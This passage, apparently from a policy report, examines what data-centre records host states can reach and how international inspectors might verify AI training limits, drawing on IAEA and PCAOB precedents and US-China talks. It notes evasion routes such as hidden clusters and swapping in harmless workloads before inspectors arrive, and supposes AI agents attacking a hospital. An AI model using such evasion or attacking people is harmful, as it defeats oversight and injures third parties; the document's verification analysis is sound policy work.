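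Customer identity is nearly the opposite case, because the customer may have signed its contract with the provider's headquarters, and the people who checked its owners may work there too. If a Kenyan official visits an American-run data centre in Nairobi, the local manager may not know which developer is using the machines. A rule like India's could help Kenya by putting the contract where Kenyan officials can demand it. A licence condition requiring the provider to answer questions about its customers within a day would achieve nearly the same, if Kenya could enforce it and American law allowed the provider to comply.

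Chip-hours are more complicated because an authority may doubt the log. The provider can send the log from anywhere, but only someone at the site can confirm that the building holds 29,000 chips and not 60,000. If a foreign authority can get the delivery records, it can compare the log with the number of chips Nvidia delivered, but it would still not know whether someone had since moved some of them to another building.

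Access to evaluation results barely depends on where the data centre is. The developer's researchers may test a model from their own offices, using rented chips in three countries, and write up the results in a shared online document. A rule about where the model was trained wouldn't give the host country any right to that document. An authority that controls access to a large market can demand it, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

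Model weights are the hardest case, because more access isn't always better. The host country can seize the disks in an emergency, but if the developer has encrypted them, it also needs the keys, which may be abroad. For routine oversight, an authority rarely needs its own copy of the weights and would have to guard it well. A storage rule like India's would create another copy for thieves to steal in every country that adopted it.

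When the developer owns the data centre, the utility is the only party in the table outside the company, so its power logs matter more. The host state then has a real advantage over other governments, but this comes from having the building and the grid connection on its territory. The state would have it even without a localisation rule.

### Inspecting data centres under an international agreement

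If two countries each agreed to limit training runs, neither could rely on its own laws to check the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review ways one government could verify another's claims about AI development. They find that many of the ideal technical solutions don't work yet, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Better chips might one day make it possible to verify how a developer used them without a visit, but until then a host state would have to let foreign inspectors in.

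Governments have often refused to allow on-site inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to them blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union did reach agreements in the early 1970s, each checked the other from outside, using satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and spies. The same method would work less well for AI. Missile silos can be counted in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers.

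The paper proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would begin with trial inspections, cover only the largest clusters and protect companies' trade secrets. Unique identity numbers on chips would make its work much easier, since inspectors could check the chips in a data hall against a list of those the manufacturer had sold.

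*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, so that a cheater who gets past one may be caught by another. Several of its measures would need something specific from the host state:

- Inspectors would visit declared data centres, and also sites where they suspected a hidden cluster.
- They would compare buildings with their design drawings, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure there was no secret room full of chips.
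- Security cameras would watch for anyone removing chips or tampering with the monitoring equipment.
- Suppliers of cooling, power and other specialised equipment would disclose documents that could reveal an undeclared site.

The host government would already have some of this information. Its building authority normally has drawings of the site, and its utilities know which buildings use a lot of power. The government would have to share these files with inspectors and make sure its secrecy laws allowed the cameras' pictures and the chip records to leave the country. The agreement would have to give permission in advance, because a government that approved each request separately could delay an inspection for months without formally refusing.

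Foreign inspectors would also have to deal with training that a developer spreads over many smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* regards this as a challenge for finding hidden clusters by inspection, but suggests that whistleblower programmes and the tracking of chips from factory to data centre could still work when each cluster is fairly small. A host state would have to protect employees who reported a secret training run to foreigners. Governments that prosecute people for revealing state secrets might find this harder to accept than cameras.

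The 2022 audit agreement could be a useful model for the rights of AI inspectors, who would choose the sites themselves, see complete records, keep what they needed and interview the engineers. An auditor's work papers describe finished work, so it did little harm that the Chinese firms knew weeks ahead which audits the PCAOB would read. But an operator can stop a training run in minutes and fill the chips with harmless work before the inspectors get there. AI inspectors would therefore need to arrive at short notice, or have access to logs that the operator couldn't change afterwards.

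Inspecting only very large clusters would take a manageable number of staff. If all 30 or so PCAOB staff stayed for the whole nine weeks, they spent about 270 staff-weeks on eight audits and some related investigations, or about 34 per audit. At that rate, visiting 50 large data centres once a year would take 1,700 staff-weeks, the work of fewer than 40 full-time inspectors. The true number could be much higher, because inspectors would have to understand chips and AI training, and frontier developers pay people with those skills very well.

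Reciprocity would be a bigger obstacle. When China's securities regulator signed the audit agreement, it said that each side could inspect relevant audit firms in the other's territory. Under a US-Chinese agreement on AI, Chinese inspectors would likewise expect to visit data centres like the one in Abilene. American officials would worry that the inspectors might learn how OpenAI connects its chips or protects its weights, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American inspectors. If either side threatened to close its stock market to force the other to accept, it would have to expect retaliation.

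The United States and China have so far taken only a first step towards talks. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In a statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. There seems to be no public sign that they have discussed inspections or data-centre records, though they may have done so in private.

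The incident channel could still help with access to records. Suppose AI agents running in a Chinese data centre attacked an American hospital, and American investigators wanted the logs. The data-centre company couldn't lawfully send them to the FBI without Beijing's approval, but the American government could use the channel to request it. Under Article 36, the Chinese authorities handle such requests according to treaties or the principle of "equality and reciprocity". They would probably expect the same help if agents from an American company later attacked someone in China.
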